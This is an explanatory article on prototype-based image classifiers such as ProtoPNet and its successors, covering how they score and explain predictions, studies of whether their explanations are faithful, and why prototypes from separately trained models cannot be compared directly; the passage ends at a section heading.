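# Prototype-based neural networks and the alignment of prototypes between models

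## How a prototype network classifies an image and explains the result

A prototype-based neural network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are parts of the network's training images. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, the network may find a close match between the bird's head and the head in one training photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, and a weaker match between the wing and a wing in another. It adds up such matches to give each species a score, and chooses the species with the highest score. The prototypes also explain the result, since a user can compare the two heads and see how many points their similarity contributed. Researchers describe such models as interpretable by design because the explanation consists of steps in the calculation. *Post hoc* methods instead estimate which pixels influenced a finished network's answer.

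Models of this kind seldom stay as they are. Engineers retrain them on new data, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, merge them with models trained elsewhere or reuse them for another task. The accuracy of the resulting model is easy to measure. Whether its explanations still mean the same thing is harder to establish, because prototype number 12 in the old model and prototype number 12 in the new one may have nothing to do with each other. Prototype alignment is the degree to which corresponding prototypes in two models respond to the same things. (The term has no connection with aligning AI systems to human intentions.)

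An earlier network by Oscar Li and colleagues used prototypes that represented whole images, and it needed a decoder to draw them. On natural photographs, the drawings were unrealistic. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, in which each prototype represents part of an image and is tied to a real piece of a training photograph, so the network needs no decoder. Most later designs keep ProtoPNet's basic structure and change one or two components.

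### From pixels to class scores

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs for labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier has a large first part that turns pixels into features and a small last part that turns features into one score per class. ProtoPNet keeps both parts and adds a layer of prototypes between them.

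The network begins with a large backbone. Chen and colleagues took theirs from standard image networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, in several sizes) pretrained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, and added two small layers on top. Together, these layers turn a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each vector is called a latent patch. The patch at the upper right of the grid corresponds roughly to the upper right of the picture, and its numbers encode the features the backbone has learned to extract there.

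A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch, so the network can measure the distance between them. ProtoPNet gives each class ten prototypes, so it has 2,000 on the usual test set, CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

For each prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to all 49 latent patches: subtract the two vectors entry by entry, square the differences, add them up. It then converts each distance into a similarity,

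similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when d² is zero. With ε = 0.0001 a perfect match has a similarity of about 9.2. The value drops steeply from there, to 4.6 at d² = 0.01, 2.4 at 0.1, 0.7 at 1 and 0.1 at 10. A near match is therefore worth far more than several vague ones.

The 49 similarities form a small map, which the software can enlarge to the size of the picture and display as a heat map. To classify the picture, the network uses only the highest value on the map, so the prototype's score depends on how closely some part of the picture resembles it but not on where that part is.

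The decision layer holds one weight for every pair of prototype and class. To score a class, it multiplies each prototype's similarity by its weight for that class and adds up the products. The softmax function then converts the class scores into probabilities.

Consider a toy network with two classes, A and B, and two prototypes for each. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, and ε is 0.0001. Suppose that a picture's nearest latent patches lie at the squared distances shown here:

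| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | −1.20 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.55 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.35 | 0.69 |
| B2 | 2 | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.41 |
| Total | | | 2.95 | −0.65 |

The network picks class A, with a probability of about 97%. The similarity formula is steeper at small distances, so halving the squared distance for A1, from 0.1 to 0.05, would add 0.65 to A's score, while halving the one for B2, from 2 to 1, would add only 0.29 to B's.

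### Training and projection

Training has to produce a backbone, prototypes and decision weights that work together, and Chen and colleagues do this in three phases.

The first phase of training changes the backbone and the prototypes but not the decision layer. The decision layer's weights stay at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class, as in the toy example. The loss, which training reduces, has three terms. Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong or unsure classifications. The cluster loss is the smallest squared distance between any latent patch of a training picture and any prototype of that picture's class, averaged over all training pictures. Reducing it pulls at least one patch of every woodpecker picture towards some woodpecker prototype. The separation loss is the negative of the same average, computed with the prototypes of all other classes instead,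 so reducing it increases those distances.

The frozen decision layer reinforces the separation loss. If a woodpecker prototype responds strongly to pictures of sparrows, its −0.5 weight to the sparrow class lowers the sparrow score on those pictures and raises the cross-entropy. Training therefore pushes prototypes towards features that distinguish one species from the others.

After this phase, a prototype is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions and does not yet correspond to any image. Projection, which programmers also call the "push", links it to a training image. Among all training images of the prototype's class, the software finds the latent patch nearest to the prototype and overwrites the prototype with it. To show the prototype, the software computes its heat map on the image that patch came from and cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

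Overwriting a trained vector could damage the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that overwriting cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the top class scores far enough above the runner-up. The required lead depends on the number of prototypes per class. With ten, it always exceeds 13.8 points, a large margin, and the theorem does not cover closer decisions. In practice, the remedy is to continue training after the projection and then project again.

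Projection can turn several prototypes into copies of one another, because they can have the same nearest patch. Papers long left this effect unreported. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports in its appendix that, under the original distance measure, its most accurate ProtoPNets for birds with a ResNet-50 backbone kept about 63% of the initial prototypes as distinct ones. The number of prototypes that a paper states as a setting is therefore only an upper limit on the number of distinct prototypes in the finished model.

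The last training phase freezes the backbone and the prototypes and adjusts only the decision layer. To avoid explanations such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker", training now also penalises the size of the weights between each prototype and the classes other than its own, which moves those weights from −0.5 towards zero. If they were zero in the toy example, A would score 3.50 and B 1.10. A would still win, with a probability of about 92%, and each score would come only from the image's similarity to that class's own prototypes.

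### One decision and the full list of prototypes

The network explains a decision by listing the points that each prototype adds to a species' score. Each row of the list shows the boxed region of the test picture, the matching prototype and the training photograph that contains it. Chen and colleagues print the top three rows for a test picture of a red-bellied woodpecker. The head matches a prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.499, which is multiplied by a decision weight of 1.180 to give 7.669 points. The wing contributes 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points and another part 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310. These three rows supply slightly more than half of the species' total of 32.736, and the figure omits the other rows. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the best match has a similarity of only 2.452 and the total is 16.886.

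The full list of prototypes describes the whole model, whereas a scoring sheet describes one picture. The list contains all 2,000 prototypes, or as many as remain after projection, with their source photographs and decision weights. An auditor can use it to find weaknesses that no single decision reveals. For example, prototypes that represent background tend to have nearest patches from many different classes, and Chen and colleagues use this pattern to remove them automatically. Duplicate prototypes are another weakness. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet class in which six of the ten prototypes represent nearly identical wing patterns.

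In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) measured how many prototypes one decision depends on. They listed prototypes from the most similar down until the listed similarities guaranteed the prediction, whatever values the unlisted prototypes might take below the lowest one listed. On birds, a ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average. PIP-Net, a design with few nonzero decision weights, needed only 18. The customary display shows the ten prototypes of one class. These can contribute most of the winning class's points and still not guarantee the result, because the guarantee also depends on prototypes that the explanation doesn't show. However, the guarantee assumes the worst case for every unlisted prototype, so 314 overstates how many a reader needs to follow the decision.

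A person may not think the two image pieces look alike, even if the network computes a high similarity between them.

### Accuracy then and now

In the original experiments, single ProtoPNets correctly classified 76.1% to 80.2% of test pictures cropped to the bird, depending on the backbone. Their accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same backbones without prototypes, and slightly higher with the two VGG backbones. Adding together the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. On a dataset of 196 car models, a combination of three reached 91.4%, and single networks came within 3 percentage points of the same backbones without prototypes.

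Newer models have surpassed those numbers. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, report 82.9% on birds and 90.8% on cars for a single ProtoPNet whose backbone is a small vision transformer, a newer type of network in which all regions of the picture exchange information. Their own model, which compares whole parts of the object and pairs of parts with prototypes for each class, reaches 91.9% and 93.3%. Its backbone is much larger, but a medium-sized version still reaches 90.7% and 92.8%.

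ProtoPNet's accuracy varies with the backbone, earlier training and tuning. With the original distance measure, Moffett and colleagues obtained between 69.2% and 84.5% on birds, depending on the backbone. Lin and Wright report 76.1% for DenseNet-161, one of the backbones that gave Moffett and colleagues 69.2%. A difference of two or three percentage points between prototype designs is therefore weak evidence that one design is better when the figures come from separate papers.

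### Variations on the design

Later networks differ from ProtoPNet in ways that affect how their prototypes can correspond to another model's. The accuracies in this table come from a comparison in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), in which an ordinary network without prototypes scores 84.2% on birds and 87.8% on cars.

| Design | Prototypes belong to | Step from similarities to classes | Birds | Cars |
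|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | one class | weighted sum | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| TesNet | one class | weighted sum | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| ProtoPShare | several classes | weighted sum | 74.7% | 86.4% |
| ProtoPool | several classes | weighted sum | 85.5% | 88.9% |
| PIP-Net | several classes | weighted sum, no negative weights | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| ProtoTree | several classes | decision tree | 82.2% | 86.6% |

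**Class-specific and shared prototypes.** Many bird species have a red crown. ProtoPNet has to learn a separate red-crown prototype for each of them, and its separation loss penalises this similarity between species. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes several ways to avoid this repetition by sharing prototypes between classes. ProtoPShare takes a trained ProtoPNet and merges its prototypes step by step. ProtoPool gives each class a number of slots and learns during training which prototype fills each slot. Each slot starts as a blend of all prototypes and gradually settles on one.

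In PIP-Net, each position in a latent patch's vector counts as a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors to project. A softmax over each patch in the grid pushes it towards having one large entry and many small ones. Whether a prototype is owned by one class or shared matters for comparing models because ownership limits the possible matches. An owned prototype has its plausible counterparts within the same class, while a shared one could correspond to any prototype in the other model.

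OPAL, Carretero and colleagues' network, still assigns each prototype to one class but fixes the prototype vectors before training. Each class receives five axes of the latent space, all at right angles to one another, and training changes only the backbone. The vectors are therefore the same in every training run, but which part of the bird corresponds to which axis still depends on the training. OPAL scores 85.6% on birds and 90.3% on cars.

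ProtoTree, by Meike Nauta and colleagues (2021), replaces the weighted sum in the decision layer with a decision tree. Each fork holds one prototype. High similarity to it sends the picture mostly down one branch, and low similarity sends it mostly down the other. The leaves hold the class scores. The explanation is the picture's path through the tree, such as "has this wing bar, lacks that beak". Forks near the top serve many classes. In Moffett and colleagues' runs on birds, ProtoTree ended up with about 200 prototypes for 200 species. A prototype's meaning depends on its place in the tree as well as on its vector. The design can be fragile. Carretero and colleagues list it at 17.5% on a set of flower pictures where ProtoPNet scores 92.1%.

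**Cosine in place of distance.** Squared distance depends on both the direction and the length of the two vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them, with a value of 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Moffett and colleagues, in a paper for WACV 2026, a computer vision conference, made this one change in five designs. They gave both measures the same kind of automatic search over training settings. These are the bird accuracies for three of the five, with distance before the arrow and cosine after it:

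| Design | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.5 → 86.5 | 69.2 → 78.6 | 69.2 → 73.4 |
| ProtoTree | 73.6 → 82.5 | 40.5 → 64.2 | 12.4 → 57.0 |
| TesNet | 86.3 → 86.2 | 74.0 → 77.4 | 66.0 → 72.5 |

Cosine does better in every cell but one, where the difference is a tenth of a point. The size of the gains can be misleading, because a ProtoTree at 12.4% failed to train within the budget. The appendix presents these runs as a measure of how easy each version is to tune, not of its best performance. On that reading, cosine makes prototype networks much less sensitive to their settings. *This Looks Better than That*, an earlier preprint from an overlapping group (Willard, Mokel and Guo, 2024), had already found that cosine-type similarity and careful tuning were enough for the original ProtoPNet to set a new accuracy record for prototypical-part models on birds.

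Most of the benefit of cosine similarity comes from ignoring vector length. For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank patches identically. When Moffett and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1 and kept ProtoPNet's distance formula, accuracy rose to 85.8% with ResNet-50 and 77.8% with DenseNet-161, within a point of cosine. The scaling did not help with VGG-19 (67.3%), so ignoring length does not explain all of the benefit. Part of the rest may arise because the distance models concentrated their information in fewer directions of the latent space.

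Using cosine similarity instead of distance also changes how many distinct prototypes a model has. The ResNet-50 ProtoPNet had 829 with cosine and 1,682 with distance. A shorter list is quicker to inspect, but two models that start with the same number of prototypes can end with very different numbers. Participants in a user study also judged the cosine matches more alike, by a ratio of 3 to 2.

### Reusing a model

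Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, usually by penalising differences between their outputs. People use it mainly to get a small model that needs little compute but keeps most of a large model's accuracy.

Imitating the outputs is enough for an ordinary classifier, but it doesn't determine a prototype network's explanation, because many different sets of similarities add up to the same scores. In the toy example, the teacher's class A gets 2.40 points from A1 and 1.10 from A2. A student that gets 1.75 points from each of two different prototypes would give the picture the same class scores. So would a student with the teacher's two prototypes in reverse order. Retraining from a new random start and merging two models have the same problem, since the loss rewards correct classes and well-separated clusters but has no term for matching another model's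 prototypes.

This creates a practical problem for anyone who has already checked the teacher. Suppose a specialist has gone through the teacher's full list of prototypes, noted what each one responds to and struck out those that fell on background. Those notes apply to the student only if someone can match its prototypes to the teacher's and say how closely they correspond.

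## Whether people see the likeness the network reports

The specialist writes a note such as "responds to a red crown" after comparing a piece of a training photograph with a piece of a test photograph. The note is wrong if the similarity score depends on something else, such as the background or traces of file compression. Such errors can exist in a single model, before anyone copies or merges it.

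### Pixels outside the box

ProtoPNet's explanation draws a box on the test picture, and a reader will assume that the similarity score comes from the pixels inside it. The software enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map into a heat map and draws the box around only the top 5% of it. This treats each latent patch as if it depended only on its own small square of the picture, but the pixels that can affect a patch, called its receptive field, usually extend much further. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that in most backbones used for prototype networks, every latent patch depends on the entire picture. The smallest average receptive field, that of VGG-19, covers about 70% of the picture.

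A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a prototype's score, but not how much they do. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside a prototype's box affect its score. For each test picture of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew its box, this time around the top 10% of the heat map. A search procedure then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each meant to lower the score. If the score depended only on pixels inside the box, it would not change.

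They ran the test on four designs with a ResNet-34 backbone, then repeated it after retraining each design with a remedy. Each arrow points from accuracy on the original pictures to accuracy on the altered ones.

| Design | Fall in score | Accuracy | Fall in score, retrained | Accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4 → 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5 → 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8 → 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2 → 77.4% |
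| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5 → 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9 → 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6 → 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6 → 81.5% |

In ProtoPNet, the best prototype lost almost a quarter of its score, and on average 13.5 more prototypes of other species overtook it. The box also moved, and the Jaccard similarity of the old and new boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 0.76.

The differences between designs are harder to interpret. ProtoPNet's similarity formula is very steep near a perfect match, so a small shift in a latent patch removes a large share of its score. TesNet uses a gentler scale, measuring similarity by projecting the patch onto the prototype. A change of background can also do harm without lowering the score much: ProtoTree's score fell by only 6.5%, but its accuracy fell by 12 points. Because the search looks for damaging changes, an ordinary change of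 background will usually do less harm.

The remedy passes each training picture through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. Sacha and colleagues also cover random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise. For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone reduced the fall in score to 5.0% and raised accuracy on the original pictures to 78.6%. The rectangles account for most of the improvement and add less training time than the second pass, which lengthens training by about 40%.

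Carmichael and colleagues restrict what a patch can depend on. Their design, PixPNet, can take its grid from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller, and it displays the exact receptive field instead of an enlarged map. To compare the two kinds of heat map, they started with an image of random noise and restored the real pixels in the map's order of importance. With a good map, restoring a few pixels is enough to recover the prototype's original score.

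| Backbone and layer | Average receptive field | Accuracy on birds | Pixels needed, exact map | Pixels needed, enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The exact map is clearly better, but small regions reduce accuracy. A PixPNet whose patches depend on the whole picture reaches 81.8%, about six points more than one whose patches depend on a tenth of it. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only design that truly localises to object parts. That description fits the first row of the table much better than the last, where the "part" is 70% of the photograph.

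### Asking people about the match

Even when the box is placed correctly, the two image pieces may not look alike. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations from four kinds of model on 950 people recruited online, 50 for each of 19 studies. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. They spotted wrong predictions at a rate statistically no different from guessing. In another task, they saw four candidate predictions, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore give people some usable information, but plausible matches also make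 wrong answers convincing.

Participants also rated the likeness of each match. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, which is practically zero. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation. That result is weak evidence, because the published p-values imply that each test used only about ten data points, too few to detect a moderate relationship.

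Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to this design because people use rating scales differently and ProtoPNet's rectangles can include parts of the bird that hardly activated the prototype. They instead outlined the region where activation exceeded 70% and showed participants two matches, each consisting of a prototype and the region it matched. Participants chose the match whose prototype and region were conceptually closer, or answered "both" or "none". The models used a ResNet-18 backbone and covered birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. Participants had to pass a qualifying test first, and two questions in every ten had known answers.

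Separate experiments asked whether the prototype's own picture marked a sensible part, and whether people could guess the model's decision from its ten strongest prototypes. These are the results for the four designs that the previous section described:

| Design | Prototype marks a sensible part | Match looks alike | People guess the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
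| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The middle column comes from 1,984 pairs of matches, and no design reached 50%. Even TesNet, which had the best figure in the study, stayed below that level, although participants accepted nearly all of its prototypes as sensible parts. So a network may match a prototype that clearly shows a beak with something other than a beak.

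Davoodi and colleagues attribute the gap to training, which rewards the network for placing each picture closer to the right class's prototypes than to those of other classes. A picture can meet this condition without closely resembling any prototype. They trained a TesNet on the seven animal classes with one prototype per class. It classified about 88% of pictures correctly, but the matches looked very unlike the prototypes.

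Participants could guess ProtoPNet's decision with 96% accuracy without judging likeness. The sheet listed each prototype's class number and relative strength, so they could count which class appeared most often and most strongly. Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Only 12% of bird pictures met that condition for ProtoPool, and its shared prototypes each had three class numbers, which made counting much less useful.

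### Changes that people hardly notice

Human studies do not establish what the network responds to when a match looks wrong. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by changing pictures in ways a person would overlook.

In their first experiment, they added noise chosen to make a prototype of a bird's head match the belly better than the head. The noise changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. On 200 correctly classified pictures, they moved at least one of the five strongest prototypes to another place in 99.5% of the pictures with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. In the belly examples, the network still named the right species. Training on deliberately disturbed pictures cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

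Such noise doesn't occur by accident, but JPEG compression, which the second experiment used, is common. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed all the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen bird species out of 200. This could happen in practice if the photographs of some classes came from a different source. When they also compressed the test pictures of those species, the three networks' accuracy was between 80% and 82%, and the examples showed sensible matches between bird parts. With uncompressed test pictures, accuracy was between 45% and 50%. In the examples, the similarity scores dropped sharply even though the compressed and uncompressed versions of a picture looked almost the same.

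The networks had evidently learned to identify certain species by compression artefacts. The explanation could not reveal this because it shows where a match is, but not which property of the region produced it. A reader would see two wings side by side and conclude that the shape or the colour mattered.

Compressing a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species, largely removed the problem. Accuracy was then between 74% and 78% on both versions of the test set, and the similarity scores varied less. But this method works only for disturbances that someone has anticipated.

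PIP-Net, which Meike Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes such disturbances part of training. It uses two versions of every training picture, made by changing things like colour and cropping. Training rewards the network when corresponding patches in the two versions activate the same prototype. This reward alone would allow a useless solution in which every patch activates the same prototype, so a second term encourages the network to use all the prototypes. A picture that contains none of the learned prototypes gets low scores for every class, so the user can tell that the model has no basis for an answer.

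This directly addresses the problem shown by the compression experiment, because it discourages the network from relying on differences that people ignore. But it covers only the kinds of change included in the training, and matching two versions of one photograph is easier than matching two different birds. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Davoodi and colleagues tested PIP-Net with people.

### Keeping to one body part

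Human studies are slow to repeat for every new model. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two automatic scores in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. The scores rely on the bird dataset's annotations, which mark the position of 15 body parts, such as the back, breast and eye, in each photograph.

To test whether a prototype is consistent, the software takes all test pictures of its class. On each picture it places a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the highest point of the heat map and records which body parts lie inside. The prototype is consistent if the same part, such as the eye, lies in the box in at least 80% of the pictures. A model's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

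The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the box holds exactly the same body parts in a picture and in a copy with random noise added, averaged over all prototypes.

Across five backbones, ProtoPNet's consistency was between 15.1% and 31.6%, and its stability between 53.8% and 60.4%. By the consistency figures, at least two thirds of its prototypes do not stay on one body part, even within a single species. TesNet's consistency was higher, between 46.8% and 63.1%.

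Huang and colleagues' own network reached between 56.5% and 72.0%. It has two new components, the first of which penalises the network when the pattern of similarities between grid positions differs from the pattern in an earlier layer, where positions still correspond closely to places in the picture. The second lets only a class's own prototypes contribute to its score. In ProtoPNet, training pushes a wing prototype for the chipping sparrow away from the nearly identical wing of the field sparrow, which can push it away from wings altogether. With ResNet-34, though, the new components account for less than half of the improvement. A different similarity measure, a penalty on similar prototypes and other changes to the training settings raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%, and the two components then raised it to 70.6%.

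These scores also have weaknesses. Carmichael and colleagues point out that the box is the same size for every network, whatever its receptive field. The score also depends on how the software draws the heat map. With the same prototypes, their VGG-13 network with the small receptive field scored 66.9% using the exact map and 48.1% using the enlarged one. A prototype that responds to yellow feathers wherever they occur would fail the test, even though a person could easily say what it means. So although a high score is good evidence that a prototype stays in one place, a low score may have several causes.

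*Tell me why* (2025) adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. The set's part annotations are precise because the software that draws the birds also records where each part is.

### Several prototypes for one feature

A prototype can pass all these tests and still add nothing to the explanation if another prototype of the same class already represents the same feature. Lin and Wright's six near-identical wing patterns are an example. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, call this prototype collapse and trace it to neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of each class draw together around their average late in training. This happens because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the classes move further apart, even after the network has learned to classify the training pictures. Since prototypes follow the features of their class,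 the prototypes of each class also draw together, and in the limit they coincide.

The argument explains the direction of the process better than its result. If every patch of every woodpecker picture had the same vector, the heat maps would be completely flat. They are not, so real networks evidently stop well short of that limit, but partial collapse is enough to produce duplicates.

Earlier designs penalize similar prototypes, but training can still produce them if they help classification enough to outweigh the penalty. AMP, a network by Jia and colleagues, instead requires the prototype vectors of each class to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. The set of all such arrangements is called a Stiefel manifold. After each training step, the software moves the vectors back into such an arrangement. Unlike OPAL's fixed axes, these vectors change during training.

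The strength of the match between a prototype u and a latent patch f is the square of their dot product, (u · f)². To score a class, AMP takes the best match for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Training steadily reduces the weights, but not below zero, which removes prototypes that contribute little. Each class begins with ten prototypes, and most bird pictures activate three in the finished model.

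Vectors at right angles can't be identical, but they can still respond to the same place, because one patch may contain both features. Jia and colleagues therefore also penalize heat maps that are spread out or that overlap.

With the constraint, AMP classified 88.4% of the bird pictures correctly and had a consistency of 76.8%, compared with 85.2% and 65.0% without it. Stability rose less, from 44.2% to 49.2%. These comparisons are valid only within the paper. Jia and colleagues report a consistency of 56.0% for the original ProtoPNet, far above the range Huang and colleagues found, so the two groups' models or measurements must differ considerably.

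Fifty participants also judged AMP's regions to be more distinct than those of ProtoPNet and TesNet. This supports the claim about redundancy but does not settle whether people see a likeness between each region and its prototype, where Davoodi and colleagues found the largest fault.

### Enough comparisons to guarantee the class

The usual display also leaves out some comparisons. *Tell me why* proposes printing on each scoring sheet the fraction of the prediction that the displayed prototypes explain. That fraction would be about half for Chen and colleagues' woodpecker.

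The standard for an abductive latent explanation is stricter, because the similarities it lists must guarantee the predicted class. The count of 314 prototypes for an average ProtoPNet decision comes from the simplest version of this method.

The toy network from the previous section, with its weights of 1 and −0.5, shows how this works. Suppose the explanation lists only A1, whose similarity was 2.40. The other three similarities could then be anywhere from 0 to 2.40. In the worst case for class A, A2 is 0 and both B prototypes are 2.40, so A scores 0 and B scores 3.60, which means one comparison is not enough. If the explanation also lists A2, at 1.10, neither B prototype can exceed that value. Class A then scores at least 2.40 and class B at most 0.45, so the answer is certain after two of the four comparisons.

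A second version uses the geometry of the latent space to narrow the ranges. Suppose a latent patch is at a distance of 0.3 from one prototype, and this prototype is at a distance of 2 from another. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 1.7 and 2.3 from the second prototype. ProtoPNet's formula turns this into a similarity between 0.17 and 0.30, without comparing the two directly. The algorithm adds pairs of patches and prototypes to the list until the ranges are narrow enough to exclude every other class. Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that use cosine similarity. They calculate the ranges from the angles between vectors, because angles obey the triangle inequality and cosine does not.

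Such a list is complete in a way that the usual ten prototypes are not. But its guarantee is only about the numbers, and would hold equally for the networks that had learned compression traces.

### What the scores still establish

Despite these results, the prototype scores still determine the output. ProtoPNet's decision layer receives only the similarities, so two pictures with the same similarities get the same class probabilities, whatever they show. Removing a prototype changes each class score by exactly the points that prototype contributed. The compression experiment is consistent with this, since the similarities in the examples fell when the traces disappeared, and the networks' accuracy fell too. The scores changed with the traces the networks were using, but nobody could tell from the picture of a wing that the networks were using them.

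A specialist can therefore rely on the statement that a prototype added 7.669 points to the woodpecker's score. Theieda that the prototype responds to a red crown is a hypothesis about why it did so. The specialist can test it by recolouring the crown in several photographs, recolouring an equally large area elsewhere for comparison, and checking which change lowers the score.

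## Why prototypes from two models cannot be compared directly, and how they can be matched

Suppose the specialist has recoloured enough crowns to be confident that one prototype responds to red ones. An engineer then retrains the network from a new random start, and the specialist wants to know which new prototype, if any, responds to red crowns. The network compares its own prototypes with latent patches by distance, but the distance between the old prototype's vector and each new one is uninformative, because the entries of a vector have a meaning only for the backbone that produced them.

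### Identical models whose prototypes lie far apart

In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues end the backbone with a sigmoid, which maps each entry, or channel, of a latent patch separately to a number between 0 and 1. In a model with only two channels, a prototype might be (0.9, 0.2) and the nearest patch of some picture (0.8, 0.3), which gives a squared distance of 0.02. If we exchange the two channels, both in the weights that produce the patches and in the prototypes, the patch becomes (0.3, 0.8) and the prototype becomes (0.2, 0.9), but the squared distance is still 0.02. This holds for every patch and every prototype, so the new model produces the same heat maps, scores and predictions as the old one.

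The old and new versions of the prototype are exactly equivalent, but the distance between them is √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99. ProtoPNet's formula therefore gives them a similarity of only 0.7, compared with 3.9 for the prototype and the patch.

Replacing a channel's value u with 1 − u has the same effect. Reversing the signs of the weights that feed the sigmoid does this to the patches, and an engineer can do it to the prototypes by hand. If p is the prototype's value in that channel, the difference u − p becomes p − u, and its square stays the same. Flipping both channels moves the prototype from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.8), a distance of 1. A model with 128 channels has 2¹²⁸ combinations of flips, about 3 × 10³⁸, not counting channel swaps.

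Such changes are called symmetries of the network's parameters. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists channel swaps for any layer that applies one function to every channel, and sign flips for tanh, which is closely related to the sigmoid. It also lists reordering the centres of radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distances to those centres, much as ProtoPNet does with its prototypes. Renumbering the prototypes along with their decision weights therefore doesn't change the model's output either. Two equivalent models can differ in the order of their prototypes and in the order of the entries within each prototype.

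If the backbone ends in a linear layer, with no sigmoid after it, rotating the patches and prototypes together also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A quarter turn moves a prototype from (0.9, 0.2) to (−0.2, 0.9), a distance of 1.30. Rotation preserves angles as well as distances, so this also holds for models that use cosine similarity. Zhao and colleagues allow any invertible map between two ordinary linear layers, including a stretch, because the later layer can undo it. A prototype layer that computes distances cannot undo a stretch, so stretching the latent space changes the similarities.

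Much of the difference between separately trained models can be of this harmless sort. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one small network several times to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. The resulting latent spaces differed by little more than a rotation or reflection. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) shows five runs of a similar network with more channels. Fitting a two-dimensional projection to each run separately gives nearly the same arrangement of digits each time, but applying the first run's projection to the other four scrambles them.

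A small distance is no better as evidence, since OPAL's fixed vectors can represent different parts of the bird in different runs.

### Differences that remain in any coordinates

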